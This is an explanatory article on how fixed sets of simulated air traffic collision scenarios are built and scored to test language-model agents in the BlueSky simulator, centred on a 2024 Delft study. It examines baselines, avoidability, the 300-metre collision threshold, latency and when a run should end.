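# Testing language-model agents on a fixed set of simulated collision scenarios: how the set is built and what its success rate shows

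## What a fixed set of collision scenarios is, and the study used as the main example

A fixed set of collision scenarios is a list of simulated traffic situations in which vehicles will collide unless something intervenes. Researchers write the list in advance and use it to test whether an automatic controller can prevent the collisions. They run the controller in each situation and count how often it keeps the vehicles apart. Because the list stays the same, they can compare the counts for different controllers.

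In the tests described here, the controller is a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. On its own, the model only produces text. It becomes an *agent* when developers connect it to tools, which are small programs it can call by name to read the state of the simulation or send it a command. In *Automatic Control With Human-Like Reasoning*, Andriuškevičius and Sun tested such agents on simulated air traffic in 2024 at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. Their best agent resolved 119 of the 120 scenarios in their set.

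The *success rate* is the share of attempts that a rule marks as resolved, and it can change with the agent, the simulator, the list of scenarios or the rule. Researchers test an agent as a *configuration*: the model together with its prompts, tools and memory, the number of agents working together, and the sampling temperature (a setting for how much chance enters into the model's choice of words). The model's name is not enough to identify the agent, since the same model can behave quite differently with another prompt or other tools. A *run* is one attempt by one configuration at one scenario.

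### Conflict, loss of separation, closest point of approach

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a minimum distance apart. For aircraft cruising between airports under radar, the usual minimums are 5 nautical miles horizontally (about 9 km) or 1,000 feet vertically (about 300 m), though both vary with the airspace and the equipment. Meeting either minimum is enough, so an aircraft may pass directly over another if it is 1,000 feet higher, and two aircraft may fly at the same altitude if they stay 5 miles apart. A *loss of separation* happens when both distances are below their minimums at the same time, even if the aircraft don't collide. Two airliners flying straight at each other at 480 knots each close 16 nautical miles a minute, so they cover the last 5 miles in only about 19 seconds.

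A *conflict* is a predicted loss of separation. Software takes the current position and velocity of every aircraft, extends each path in a straight line, and checks whether any pair will come too close. The *closest point of approach* is the moment when two aircraft would be nearest to each other if neither changed course or speed, and also the distance between them at that moment. The calculation doesn't account for pilots' intentions, so if a pilot is about to turn away or level off, the software will still report a conflict until the aircraft does so.

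*Automatic Control With Human-Like Reasoning* (Andriuskevicius, 2024), the master's thesis behind the Delft study, includes a readout that shows all of these. Three airliners are flying at 30,000 feet towards a single point, from the north, the east and the south. The northern and eastern aircraft are 50.38 nautical miles apart. On their present courses, they will lose separation in 195 seconds and reach their closest point in 218 seconds, when they will be 0.00 nautical miles apart.

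### The Delft study

Most earlier work with language models in aviation dealt with text, such as summarising ground delay programmes or sorting regulations and weather reports. Andriuškevičius and Sun wanted to find out whether a language model could resolve conflicts without a human and explain its decisions. The explanations mattered to them at least as much as the ability to resolve conflicts. Other researchers had already trained automatic controllers by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. Andriuškevičius grants that these can find good solutions, but objects that they give no reasons and that controllers hesitate to act on advice they don't understand. The long-term hope in the thesis is an assistant that watches the airspace day and night, deals with conflicts, and tells both the controller and the pilots what it is doing. The experiment is much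 more limited, giving the agent one prepared conflict at a time between two, three or four aircraft, which it tries to resolve before moving on to the next.

The study uses BlueSky, an open-source air traffic simulator that accepts short typed commands. The agent has tools that list all aircraft, list the pairs in conflict, watch the traffic for a chosen number of seconds, and send a command. It decides which tools to use and when. Each response from the simulator goes back into the agent's prompt, and the loop continues until the agent stops calling tools.

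With the three converging airliners, a GPT-4o agent (GPT-4o is a model from OpenAI) first asked for the aircraft and the conflicts and found three pairs in trouble. It turned the southbound aircraft to a heading of 225 degrees. That left one pair. It then ordered the aircraft coming from the east down by 2,000 feet, asked again, and got the reply that no conflicts remained, at which point it declared the job finished. The descending aircraft had lost only 673 feet by then, with the other one about 20 nautical miles away. So the agent stopped when the *prediction* was clear, while the aircraft was still on its way to a safe altitude. (The 2,000 feet is no accident. The instructions to the Delft agents asked for twice the usual vertical distance.)

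Andriuškevičius and Sun also built a version with three agents. A planner studies the traffic and writes a plan in ordinary language, an executor turns the plan into BlueSky commands, and a verifier watches the result and writes a new plan if conflicts persist. They say they separated the planner from the executor because language models seem to reason worse when they have to produce strictly formatted output.

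Either version can also have an *experience library*, a searchable store of notes on past conflicts. After an agent has dealt with a conflict, a language model writes a short description of the situation and labels each command as helpful if it removed at least one conflicting pair, or unhelpful if it did not. It also adds a sentence on why each command worked or failed. It converts absolute values into relative ones, such as "climb to 22,000 feet" into "climb 2,000 feet", so that the notes apply at other altitudes. When an agent later meets a conflict, it describes the situation and receives the note with the most similar description among those with the same number of aircraft and the same type of geometry. The note comes with a warning that the two conflicts are similar but not identical.

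The study tested eight configurations, which combined two models (GPT-4o and Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta), one agent or three, and the library on or off. Each configuration was run on all 120 scenarios, for a total of 960 runs. A single GPT-4o agent with the library did best, resolving 119 conflicts. The one it missed ended in a loss of separation but not a collision. A single Llama3-70B agent without the library did worst, resolving 62.

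The success rate measures only whether the aircraft stayed apart, although Andriuškevičius and Sun call the agents' explanations their most important result. A demonstration in the thesis shows that an agent can resolve a conflict even when it words an instruction wrongly. GPT-4o resolved a three-aircraft conflict and explained each step, but it told an aircraft at about 34,350 feet to "descend" to 36,000. The typed command contained only the target altitude, so BlueSky made the aircraft climb, which resolved the conflict. A pilot hearing that instruction over the radio would have had to ask what it meant.

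Both models date from 2024, so the score of 119 doesn't indicate whether a current model would do better or worse. The two later tests described below cite the Delft study but use their own traffic situations, so they provide no newer score on the same 120 scenarios.

### Two later tests

Xue, Verma and colleagues, in *Towards Naturalistic Human-Machine Teaming with LLM Agents*, describe a project at NASA's Ames Research Center that also uses BlueSky. They propose a team of language-model agents that handle different parts of a controller's work and communicate with each other in plain language. They built two of these agents and tested them separately. One translates spoken-style instructions into simulator commands, and the other avoids collisions.

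The collision-avoiding agent is GPT-2, a small model from 2019. It has no tools. A program describes the traffic to it as text in a fixed format, and it picks one of five options: straight on, or a turn of 22.5 or 45 degrees to either side. It has to guide one aircraft past five others to a waypoint, with all movement in the horizontal plane. A separate program calls it only when it detects a conflict. The team ran 1,000 episodes and counted one as a success if the aircraft reached the waypoint without a collision, though the paper does not state how close two aircraft must come to count as colliding.

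Reinforcement learning raised GPT-2's success rate from 65.9% to 94.8%, reducing failures from 341 to 52 in 1,000 episodes. The abstract cites a rise "up to 96.1%", but in the results that figure belongs to a conventional neural network, with about 12,000 adjustable numbers, which the team trained for comparison. Before any training, the same kind of network chose its turns more or less at random and still succeeded in 64.3% of episodes. GPT-2 before reinforcement learning was hardly better than that. The Delft set, by contrast, is designed so that an agent that does nothing should score zero.

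Xue and colleagues also criticize the Delft study for reporting little about the quality of the solutions, such as how much further the aircraft had to fly. Their own results suggest the criticism is fair. The success rates of the trained GPT-2 and the trained network differ by 1.3 percentage points, but GPT-2 earned a clearly lower average reward, which the team attributes to unnecessary turns and detours.

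Sharifi, Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction*, studied small delivery drones, again in BlueSky. They took Qwen-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, and trained it further on more than 38,000 examples in which a hand-written set of rules had chosen whether a drone should accelerate, hold its speed or decelerate. They tested the model in three traffic scenarios, with ten episodes each according to the caption of the results table. In every episode, the model controlled ten drones and the hand-written rules controlled the rest.

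Success here is the fraction of the model's drones that finish without a near mid-air collision. After the extra training, it rose from 0.12 to 0.77 in one scenario, from 0.20 to 0.62 in another, and from 0.05 to 0.52 in the third. These rates aren't directly comparable with the Delft study's 119 out of 120, because Sharifi and colleagues score each drone, whereas the Delft study scores the whole situation and fails it if even one pair of aircraft comes too close. The drone test's success rates would be lower under the Delft rule. Even in its best scenario, the trained model averaged one near mid-air collision per episode, so far fewer than 77% of the episodes can have been free of them. The drone test also had much denser traffic, with 25 to 30 drones on crossing and merging routes.

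A success rate like this means little unless the reader knows what the scenarios contained, what counted as success, and how a controller with no skill would have scored. The Delft figure is in some ways simpler than the other two, because every scenario was meant to end in a collision and the agent kept the aircraft properly separated in all but one. But 120 is not a large number of scenarios, one program generated them all, and the agent could consult notes on past conflicts. Someone who sees "119 of 120" in an abstract will probably take it to mean "99% reliable" without noticing that this is a further claim.

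## Building scenarios that end in collision unless the agent acts

A short program generated all 120 Delft scenarios. Each is a text file of commands that BlueSky runs when it loads the file. Andriuškevičius and Sun give the program in pseudocode, so readers can see how the scenarios are made and check whether they have to end in a collision.

### How the program places the aircraft

The program switches on conflict detection, then creates the first aircraft with a random type, position, heading, altitude and speed. For each additional aircraft, it picks an existing one at random and uses the BlueSky command CRECONFS to create a new aircraft in conflict with it. The fourth aircraft, for example, may be in conflict with any of the first three.

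The relevant inputs to CRECONFS are the angle between the two aircraft's headings, their distance at the closest point of approach, their difference in altitude, the times until they lose horizontal and vertical separation, and the new aircraft's speed. The program always sets the closest distance to 0, so the two aircraft reach the same horizontal position at the same moment. The angle depends on the type of conflict, and the two times and the speed are random.

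The set contains 120 scenarios, 40 each with two, three and four aircraft. There are 30 of each of four types: head-on, T-formation (perpendicular paths), parallel, and converging (several paths towards one point). In half the scenarios all the aircraft fly level at the same altitude, and in the other half some of them climb or descend. If the set is balanced across these features, each of the 24 combinations has five scenarios, which is too few to say much about any single combination. The name "parallel" is a little misleading. Aircraft on two separate parallel lines never meet, so if two aircraft have the same heading and a closest distance of 0, one must be catching up with the other from behind.

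### The closest-approach calculation

Let *r* be the position of aircraft B as seen from aircraft A, and let *v* be B's velocity minus A's. After a time *t*, B's position relative to A is *r* + *vt*. The square of the distance between them is *r·r* + 2*t*(*r·v*) + *t*²(*v·v*), where the dot means multiplying the east parts together, multiplying the north parts together, and adding the two results. The distance is smallest when the rate of change of this expression is zero, which happens at

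*t* = −(*r·v*) / (*v·v*)

Suppose A flies north at 8 nautical miles a minute and B flies west at 7. B starts 28 miles east and 32 miles north of A, so *r* = (28, 32). B's velocity is (−7, 0) and A's is (0, 8), so *v* = (−7, −8). Then *r·v* = −196 − 256 = −452 and *v·v* = 49 + 64 = 113, which gives *t* = 452/113 = 4 minutes. By then B has moved 28 miles west and A has moved 32 miles north, so they are at the same point.

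The aircraft lose separation a little earlier, when they are 5 miles apart. They start about 42.5 miles apart and approach each other at √113, or about 10.63, miles a minute. At that speed the last 5 miles take about 28 seconds, so they lose separation about 212 seconds after the start. CRECONFS solves the same problem backwards, using the speeds, the angle and the 212 seconds to calculate where to put B.

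Each CRECONFS command arranges one meeting between two aircraft. A scenario with four aircraft has six pairs, but the program arranges meetings for only three of them and leaves the other three to chance. Often this only adds a few unplanned conflicts, but it can also cause problems.

One readout in the thesis lists three aircraft with the callsigns that the program uses, FLIGHT1 to FLIGHT3, all at 29,600 feet. FLIGHT1 is heading southeast, and the other two are flying towards it from the opposite direction. Based on their coordinates and speeds, each will lose separation with FLIGHT1 in about 114 seconds. But FLIGHT2 and FLIGHT3 are only about 2.7 nautical miles apart, so they have already lost separation before the agent acts. (The gap is 2.72 miles in the log of a Llama3-70B run on what appears to be the same scenario.) The program probably placed both aircraft against FLIGHT1 with the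 same time to loss of separation and never checked them against each other. No agent can prevent a loss of separation that exists at the start, so every agent would fail this scenario under a strict scoring rule.

### Climbs, descents and the do-nothing agent

A closest distance of 0 means a collision if all the aircraft are level at the same altitude, but if some are climbing or descending, it means only that their paths cross on the map. CRECONFS takes the horizontal and vertical times as separate inputs, and the program draws both at random, so the aircraft may be at different altitudes when their paths cross.

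Suppose A flies level and B starts 4,750 feet above it, descending at 25 feet a second (1,500 feet a minute, the rate in one of the thesis's readouts). B comes within 1,000 feet of A's altitude after 150 seconds, passes through it at 190 seconds, and is 1,000 feet below it at 230. When their horizontal paths cross at 240 seconds, B is 1,250 feet, or about 380 metres, below A. The Delft software would not log a crash here, because it logs one only when two aircraft come within 300 metres of each other.

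The aircraft still lose separation. They are less than 5 miles apart from 212 to 268 seconds and less than 1,000 feet apart vertically from 150 to 230 seconds, so they break both minimums for the 18 seconds between 212 and 230. If B had instead come within 1,000 feet vertically at 100 seconds, it would have been clear again by 180 seconds, before the aircraft came within 5 miles of each other. They would never have lost separation, and an agent that did nothing would have passed.

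This example assumes that B keeps descending. If BlueSky makes it level off at A's altitude, B will be there from 190 seconds and the two will collide at 240 seconds. The pseudocode doesn't specify which happens. Aircraft in the simulator can also depart from their instructions for other reasons. In the BlueSky support thread *how to disconnect CD / CR algorithm* (2023), Jacco Hoekstra, one of the simulator's developers, warns that performance limits can change an aircraft's rate of climb or airspeed.

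The simplest way to check that every scenario ends in a collision unless the agent acts is to run each one without sending any commands. This *do-nothing agent* needs no language model, so running it on all 120 scenarios would take very little compute. Researchers could then repair or remove any scenario that ends without a collision. Andriuškevičius and Sun do not report running this check. They state, as an assumption of the design, that the aircraft would inevitably collide without intervention. The geometry supports this assumption for the level half of the set, but someone would have to run the other half to know whether it holds there.

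Some indirect evidence suggests that few of the scenarios with climbs and descents resolve themselves. The single Llama3-70B agent succeeded in around 60% of the level scenarios but only about 40% of those with climbs and descents. If many of the second group had needed no action, its success rate there would probably have been higher, though an agent can also fail by intervening in a situation that would have resolved itself.

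A do-nothing run would also show whether something else in the simulator was keeping the aircraft apart. BlueSky has its own software for resolving conflicts, which would make any agent seem successful if it were on. In the same thread, Joost Ellerbroek, another developer, notes that it is off by default. The collisions in the Delft results suggest that it was off in those tests too.

### Whether the agent could have prevented the collision

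A scenario can also be impossible to solve. If two aircraft start a few seconds from impact, no command can prevent the collision, and the scenario will lower every agent's score regardless of ability. The second condition is therefore that every scenario must be *avoidable*, meaning that at least one permitted sequence of commands prevents the collision.

Many of an agent's failures can come from scenarios that no action could resolve. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction*, Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary (2023) trained a neural network to steer one aircraft around another in the horizontal plane and then back to its route. In training, both aircraft usually started on a circle and flew towards its centre, which made a conflict likely. The trained system succeeded in 98% of over 10,000 random test situations. In most of the failures, the aircraft had started so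 close together, and at such an angle, that the conflict was apparently inevitable.

Suppose there were exactly 10,000 situations and 200 failures. If "most" of the failures were inevitable, at least 101 of them were. Excluding those 101 leaves 9,800 successes in 9,899 situations, or 99.0%. If all 200 were inevitable, the rate is 100%. So the system's success rate in the situations it could have resolved is between 99% and 100%.

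Osipychev and colleagues judged some failures inevitable after the runs, from a plot of the starting positions. A researcher who sees the failures before deciding which were inevitable can raise almost any success rate, even in good faith. It is much safer to check the scenarios before any agent runs them. To their credit, the team still called the number of failures relatively high and wanted a separate safety layer on top of the system.

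Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, instead use a fixed rule to decide whether a crash was avoidable. One language model writes scenarios for CARLA, a driving simulator, in which two other cars try to make the car under test crash. A more capable model gives it advice whenever the search stops improving. A program then labels each crash avoidable if, at any sampled moment in the last two seconds before impact, the tested car had at least 5 metres of free space to the side or more clear road ahead than it needed to stop. The stopping distance is *v*²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5 metres, where *v* is the speed in metres per second, 6.5 is the assumed braking in metres per second squared, and 1.5 is a safety margin.

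The rule labelled 39.80% of the crashes avoidable with CARLA's built-in controller at a speed limit of 60 miles an hour, and 80.27% with the same controller at about 48 miles an hour. With TransFuser TraverseV4, a controller that learned to drive from examples, it labelled 84.06% avoidable in the 60-mile-an-hour setup.

Part of the difference between the two speeds may come from the rule. Suppose a car drives at a constant speed into a stationary obstacle, with no room on either side. At 60 miles an hour it covers 53.6 metres in the last two seconds but needs 56.8 metres to stop, so the crash is unavoidable. At 48 miles an hour it covers 42.9 metres and needs 36.9, so the crash is avoidable. At either speed, braking three seconds before impact would have prevented the crash. The rule can't be the whole explanation, because Ghazal and colleagues also tested PAFOT, an older program that searches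 for crashes with a genetic algorithm, and about 31% of its crashes were avoidable at either speed.

The rule also classifies individual crashes rather than scenarios. It uses the car's position two seconds before impact, which depends partly on how the controller had driven until then. A bad controller can therefore steer into a position it cannot escape, and the rule will label the crash "unavoidable" even though the scenario was avoidable. The team describe the rule as weak evidence, admit that they chose its numbers themselves, and say it cannot replace *reachability analysis*, which computes every position a vehicle could still reach.

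For the Delft set there is a simpler argument. If any agent has ever resolved a scenario, the scenario is avoidable. The best configuration resolved 119 of the 120, and when Andriuškevičius and Sun improved the prompts and ran the missing one again, it resolved that too. So every scenario in the set is avoidable, at least by their own scoring. (If the scenario with two aircraft 2.7 miles apart belongs to the 120, that scoring must have ignored the loss of separation at the start.)

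### How well a simpler controller would do

If every Delft scenario ends in a collision unless the agent acts, an agent that does nothing scores 0 out of 120, and every success must come from a command the agent gave. This is an advantage over the NASA test, where a network that turned more or less at random succeeded in most episodes.

The command did not necessarily require much skill. A fixed rule could tell one aircraft to climb 2,000 feet immediately, whatever the situation. Andriuškevičius and Sun wrote in a prompt that a change of altitude takes about 25 seconds per 1,000 feet, so the climb would take about 50 seconds, or 80 seconds at the slower rate of 1,500 feet a minute. Both are shorter than the times to loss of separation in the thesis's opening readouts, which run from about 113 to 202 seconds. In a level conflict between two aircraft, the first 1,000 feet of the climb are enough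 to keep them separated.

The rule extends to more aircraft. The first stays at its altitude, the second climbs 2,000 feet, the third descends 2,000 and the fourth climbs 4,000. If they all start at the same altitude and take 25 seconds per 1,000 feet, every pair is at least 1,000 feet apart after 75 seconds. (At 1,500 feet a minute this takes 120 seconds, which is slightly too long for the tightest of the readouts.) The rule does not use the aircraft's positions or where they are going, but it should still clear most or all of the 60 level scenarios, and perhaps some of the others by luck. The single Llama3-70B agent without the library resolved 62 of the 120, so it quite possibly did no better than this rule.

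GPT-4o's 119 is much harder to match with such a rule, because when aircraft are already climbing or descending, a fixed climb can take one of them into the path of another. Andriuškevičius and Sun compare their agents only with one another, so their results don't show how much harder. A comparison with the fixed rule would be useful, because GPT-4o's usual solution was similar to it. They observe that GPT-4o strongly preferred changing altitude to changing heading.

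Random commands are another useful baseline, and they may do surprisingly well. In the example with A and B, suppose A turns to a random heading at the start. If it turns more than about 12 degrees either way, the aircraft will pass at least 5 miles apart. Only about 24 of the 360 degrees leave them in conflict, so a random heading works about 93% of the time (ignoring the time the turn takes). The success rate is this high because the program aims the aircraft exactly at each other, so almost any change makes them miss. A conflict in which the aircraft would pass 3 miles apart is in one way a better test, because a small turn in the wrong direction brings them closer together. With three or four aircraft, random commands should do worse, since a turn away from one aircraft may be a turn towards another.

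A baseline can also be built into the score. *AirTrafficGen* (Gould, De Ath and colleagues, 2025) does this for a related task in which language models write traffic scenarios. It divides the number of errors a model makes by the number that random choices produce, and subtracts the result from 1. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than chance. Applying the same formula to the NASA results, with failures as the errors, shows how GPT-2 compares with chance more clearly than the success rates do. In 1,000 episodes, the random network failed 357 times, while GPT-2 failed 341 times before reinforcement learning and 52 times afterwards. GPT-2 therefore scores 1 − 341/357 = 0.04 before and 1 − 52/357 = 0.85 after, compared with success rates of 65.9% and 94.8%.

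The last baseline is a conventional algorithm for resolving conflicts, which BlueSky already includes. According to its documentation, a single command turns conflict resolution on. The default method is the *modified voltage potential*, in which aircraft push each other apart somewhat like electric charges, and other methods are available. *iFly in BlueSky* (van Baardwijk, 2026), a Delft thesis, implements and compares a further detection and resolution model in the simulator. An agent can be useful without beating such an algorithm, since the Delft study was meant to produce explanations as well as solutions. But if free software resolves all 120 scenarios in a fraction of a second, an agent that resolves 119 gives up a little performance in exchange for explanations and is not an advance in resolving conflicts.

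Baselines matter even more because each group tends to build its own test. Groot, Leto and colleagues (2024), also at Delft, complain in *BlueSky-Gym* that researchers applying reinforcement learning to air traffic have no common basis for comparing their methods. In response, they built a set of shared test environments on BlueSky. When two groups use different scenarios, a baseline that both have run is often the only way to tell which scenarios were harder.

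### Random, hand-made, recorded and model-written scenarios

The Delft program draws its scenarios at random within fixed patterns. This takes little effort and gives the researchers exact control over the number of aircraft and the type of conflict, but the scenarios may not look much like real traffic. Pelegrín and Cerulli (2024), who treat conflict resolution as an optimisation problem, complain in *Aircraft Conflict Resolution* that the standard test sets are unrealistic, because either all the flights move towards a common point or everything is completely random. The Delft set has something of both, since its first aircraft can be anywhere and the others then fly exactly at one another.

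Experts can write scenarios by hand instead, as they do when they train and assess human controllers. Gould and colleagues describe this as slow and expensive, which limits the number and variety of scenarios. But experts know how traffic really arrives. For example, controllers hand aircraft to the next sector of airspace without creating an immediate problem there, so a designer should keep a new aircraft clear of relevant traffic for at least two minutes. Traffic is relevant if it comes within 20 nautical miles of the new aircraft at overlapping altitudes.

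The Delft scenarios can leave very little time to act. In one, FLIGHT1 and FLIGHT2 start about 27 miles apart and fly towards each other at a combined 708 knots, so they are within 20 miles of each other in less than 40 seconds. Andriuškevičius and Sun point out that their conflicts are imminent and would be extremely hard for a human controller, but that difficulty is mostly lack of time. A program that can order a climb within a few seconds is less affected by this, so the same scenario may not be hard for an agent in the same way.

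Recorded traffic is the obvious source of realistic scenarios, but it has two limitations. The first is that recordings cover only a limited range of situations. Fabian, Bouaynaya and Paglione, from the US Federal Aviation Administration and Rowan University, derive a mathematical method to get around this for systems that keep drones clear of other aircraft, which testers evaluate by replaying either simple geometric encounters or recorded traffic. The second is that human controllers have already resolved most of the conflicts in the recordings, so testers have to alter a recording to restore a conflict. Gould and colleagues cite studies from the early 2000s that did this with algorithms, but the altered traffic is only partly real.

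Language models can now write scenarios too. In AirTrafficGen, a program turns the routes through a sector into a network of points 20 miles apart. The model receives this network and a description of the desired scenario, and returns each aircraft's entry time, route and speed (fast or slow). An interaction occurs when two aircraft are at the same point at the same time or swap points in one step, so another program can count the interactions and check whether the scenario matches the description.

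Gould and colleagues tested whether language models could write such scenarios for ten invented sectors. In three of the tests, the model had to write traffic with no interactions as the number of aircraft, the length of the scenario or the complexity of the sector increased. In the fourth, it had to produce an exact number of interacting pairs, from one to five, among ten aircraft. Most models did hardly better than random choice in the fourth test, but GPT-5 did almost perfectly in all four. The experiments together cost less than 150 dollars. The models date from 2025, so current ones may well do better. An interaction here only means that two aircraft come within 20 miles of each other, so to get scenarios that end in a collision, somebody would still have to convert the model's list into exact positions and run the do-nothing agent.

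The same caution applies to the driving scenarios in Teach-to-Crash. A program checks each scenario's format and corrects speeds outside the permitted range. The prompts also include an instruction not to send both of the other cars to the same place at once, but no program checks that the scenarios follow it. Ghazal and colleagues keep searching for scenarios that make one particular controller crash, and it crashed in an average of 90.79% of the scenarios the search produced. That percentage measures how well the search finds crashes, not how often the controller would crash in scenarios written without watching it drive, like the Delft program's.

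## Running the agent and deciding what counts as success

A run starts when a program loads a scenario file into BlueSky and gives the agent its prompt. In the Delft study, the prompt describes the agent's role, task and tools, and the separation it has to keep.

### One run from start to finish

Andriuškevičius and Sun print a short run in which GPT-4o handles two airliners, both at 16,200 feet. GPT-4o lists the aircraft, then monitors the traffic for 10 seconds with a tool, which reports a conflict between them. It orders one to climb to 18,000 feet and monitors for another 20 seconds, and the tool reports no conflicts. GPT-4o then writes a closing message without calling a tool, which ends the run. Given the same conflict, Llama3-70B orders the same aircraft to descend to 14,000 feet and stops after monitoring for 10 seconds.

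In this run, the tool listed each conflicting pair for the agent, with the times and distances already calculated, so the test measures how well an agent resolves conflicts but hardly measures whether it can detect them. The agent still has to read the list correctly, which Llama3-70B sometimes failed to do. Every scenario also contains a conflict, so an agent isn't penalized for always intervening. To test detection, researchers could remove the conflict reports, give the agent only positions and speeds, and include some traffic that needs no action. The 2024 models would probably have done worse on such a test, given their arithmetic mistakes described below.

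Because each result goes back into the prompt, the model's earlier mistakes stay there too. Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in radio conversations in *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*. Their models play the controller and reply to a real pilot's messages, which are fixed in advance, over 36 exchanges. In some conversations the model's own replies stay in the history, and in others the researchers replace them with what the real controller said. By the 24th exchange, one model with its own replies in the history was acknowledging everything, and it answered only "Roger" when it should have handed the pilot over to the next facility. With the real controller's replies in the history, it made the handover and gave the right frequency. A bad command late in a run can therefore come from a much earlier mistake.

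### Whether the clock runs while the model computes

The aircraft move only while the simulator's clock is running. If the clock stops while the model computes, slow and fast models face the same traffic, but if the clock keeps running, a slow model may answer too late.

Andriuškevičius and Sun call the interaction "real-time" but do not say how they treated the model's computing time. Their log of the three converging airliners, the run described at the start, contains conflicting evidence. The agent listed the aircraft and then asked for conflicts, and the distances in the second reply match the positions in the first to within about 0.02 nautical miles. The aircraft close that distance in about a tenth of a second, so the clock can hardly have been running between the two requests. Later in the log, one aircraft flies about 12 miles between a conflict report and the next list of aircraft,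 which takes about 83 seconds at its speed. It has lost 673 feet by then, which takes only 27 seconds at 1,500 feet a minute. So almost a minute passed between the report and the start of the descent, although the agent had not asked to wait. Someone may have paused the simulator by hand to take the screenshots, but that is a guess.

Where the model runs can greatly affect the agent's score. The team tried running Llama3-70B on DelftBlue, the university's computing cluster, where it processed only 10.41 prompt tokens a second (a token is a word or part of a word). A conflict between four aircraft can fill a prompt of 8,000 tokens, which would take 768 seconds, or nearly 13 minutes, to process before the model wrote anything. The team found this too slow and instead used Groq, a cloud service that processed about 38,500 tokens a second and needed 0.2 seconds for the same prompt.

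Llama3-70B should score about the same on either machine if the simulation clock is stopped while the agent works. If the clock keeps running, the agent would probably score close to zero on DelftBlue. Reading a single 2,100-token prompt there would take about 202 seconds, which is as long as the longest time to loss of separation given earlier, and the agent needs several prompts before it sends its first command.

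A latency rule can matter on fast hardware too. Suppose two level aircraft will lose separation in 113 seconds, and one of them can climb at 1,500 feet a minute. It needs 40 seconds to climb 1,000 feet, so the agent must send the order within 73 seconds. If the agent sends it on its fourth call to the model, it succeeds when each call takes 5 seconds (20 seconds in total) but fails when each call takes 20 seconds (80 seconds in total).

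Stopping the simulation clock during each model call is reasonable in a study of how agents decide, provided the researchers report it. Letting the clock run is closer to real use, but the score then also depends on how busy the server is. A compromise is to stop the clock during each call and then advance it by a fixed number of seconds, which keeps the runs repeatable. Under any of these rules, researchers can record how long each call took, as Ghazanfari and colleagues did for all 540 of their conversations.

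### The scoring rule and the 300-metre threshold

Under the Delft rule, a run scores 1 if the aircraft stay separated throughout, 0 if they lose separation without a near miss, and −1 if there is a near miss or collision. BlueSky doesn't report collisions, and aircraft that collide keep flying. An agent could therefore wait until two aircraft had flown through each other, ask for conflicts, and be told there were none. For this reason, the score must be based on the whole flight rather than the agent's last conflict report.

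Andriuškevičius and Sun added a small program to BlueSky that calculates the straight-line distance between aircraft every 0.1 seconds from their horizontal and vertical distances. It logs a crash if that distance is below 300 metres, so a "collision" in their results can be a near miss.

They also tried smaller thresholds, such as 200 metres, but some aircraft passed through the zone between two updates without being logged. Checking more often slightly delayed communication between BlueSky and the agent, especially with many conflicting pairs, so they settled on 300 metres.

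That explanation is a little odd. Two aircraft flying head-on at 480 knots each close at about 494 metres a second. On a direct hit, they are within 200 metres of each other for 0.81 seconds (400/494), which leaves time for eight checks. The program could miss them only if the checks were actually more than 0.1 seconds apart. At one check a second, for example, a 200-metre threshold would miss about a fifth of direct hits at this speed, while a 300-metre threshold would catch them all, because the aircraft would be within it for 1.21 seconds. It would be better to apply the closest-approach formula to the interval between consecutive checks. The program would then find the smallest distance even if it fell between checks, so the researchers could make the threshold as small as they like.

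The 300 metres equal 984 feet, almost exactly the 1,000 feet of vertical separation that aircraft need. A run therefore scores −1 if one aircraft passes 980 feet directly above another, only 20 feet short of the minimum, but 0 if the two miss each other by 350 metres at the same altitude, which is far more dangerous. The Delft agents mostly changed altitudes, and the scenarios aim the aircraft exactly at each other, so some of the logged collisions may have been climbs or descents that fell slightly short of the required separation.

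Averaging these scores would hide differences in how often agents collide. An agent that loses separation in all ten of its runs totals 10 × 0 = 0, and an agent that resolves five and has five collisions also totals 5 × 1 + 5 × (−1) = 0. Almost anyone would rather have the first agent near real aircraft, yet the success rate ranks the second one higher, at 50% against 0%. Changing the collision score from −1 to −100 would lower the second agent's total to −495, but choosing that number requires a judgment about how bad a collision is. Andriuškevičius and Sun avoid the problem by reporting how many runs fell into each class.

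Researchers can also count pairs of aircraft instead of runs. *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (2025), which tests conventional algorithms in BlueSky, uses the *intrusion prevention rate*:

(number of conflicts − number of losses of separation) / number of conflicts

If four aircraft form six conflicting pairs and the agent resolves five of them, the rate is 5/6, or 83%, while the Delft rule counts the run as a failure. The rate works well for encounters between two aircraft, which is what that study simulates. With more aircraft, an agent could raise its rate by creating new conflicts and resolving them. For example, if it fails to resolve the only initial conflict but creates and resolves three new ones, its rate goes from 0/1 to 3/4.

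### When the run ends

The agent decides when it has finished, but the tester has to decide how long the simulation continues after that, because aircraft can still lose separation once the agent stops. One of the Delft failures happened this way, in a rerun with revised prompts, three GPT-4o agents and the experience library. The plan called for a descending aircraft to hold its current altitude but did not give the altitude as a number, so the executor changed nothing. The verifier monitored the traffic for 50 seconds, as the plan prescribed, detected no immediate conflict, and stopped. Shortly afterwards the aircraft, still descending, lost separation.

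The simulation was still running, so the team logged the failure. If they had scored the run when the verifier stopped, it would have counted as resolved.

The 50 seconds came from a rule in the revised prompt requiring the planner to allow enough time for the slowest manoeuvre in its plan. It estimates when the ordered manoeuvres will be complete and does not account for an aircraft whose order was never sent.

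Even a correct "no conflicts" result can be misleading while an aircraft is changing altitude, because the prediction assumes the climb or descent will continue. The agent with the three airliners could stop early because it had ordered a large enough descent.

Suppose instead that the agent had ordered one of two level aircraft down by only 500 feet, with 150 seconds left before they lose separation. During the 20-second descent, the software predicts that the aircraft will be 3,750 feet apart vertically when they pass, so it reports no conflict. The conflict returns once the aircraft levels off 500 feet below the other one. An agent that checked for conflicts during the descent and then stopped would fail without receiving a warning.

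A safer rule is to run the simulation until every pair of aircraft is more than 5 miles apart and moving further apart (*r·v* is positive, in the earlier notation). After that, no pair can lose separation unless an aircraft turns or changes speed. The rule also needs a time limit, because aircraft flying side by side at the same speed never move apart.

An agent that watches for too short a time can also intervene when it should have waited. In a run with Llama3-70B, the planner ordered an altitude change of 4,000 feet, which takes about 100 seconds based on the figure in the revised prompt. Before the aircraft had reached the new altitude, the verifier saw that the conflict remained and wrote a new plan. The new plan had two aircraft climbing towards each other, and they collided.

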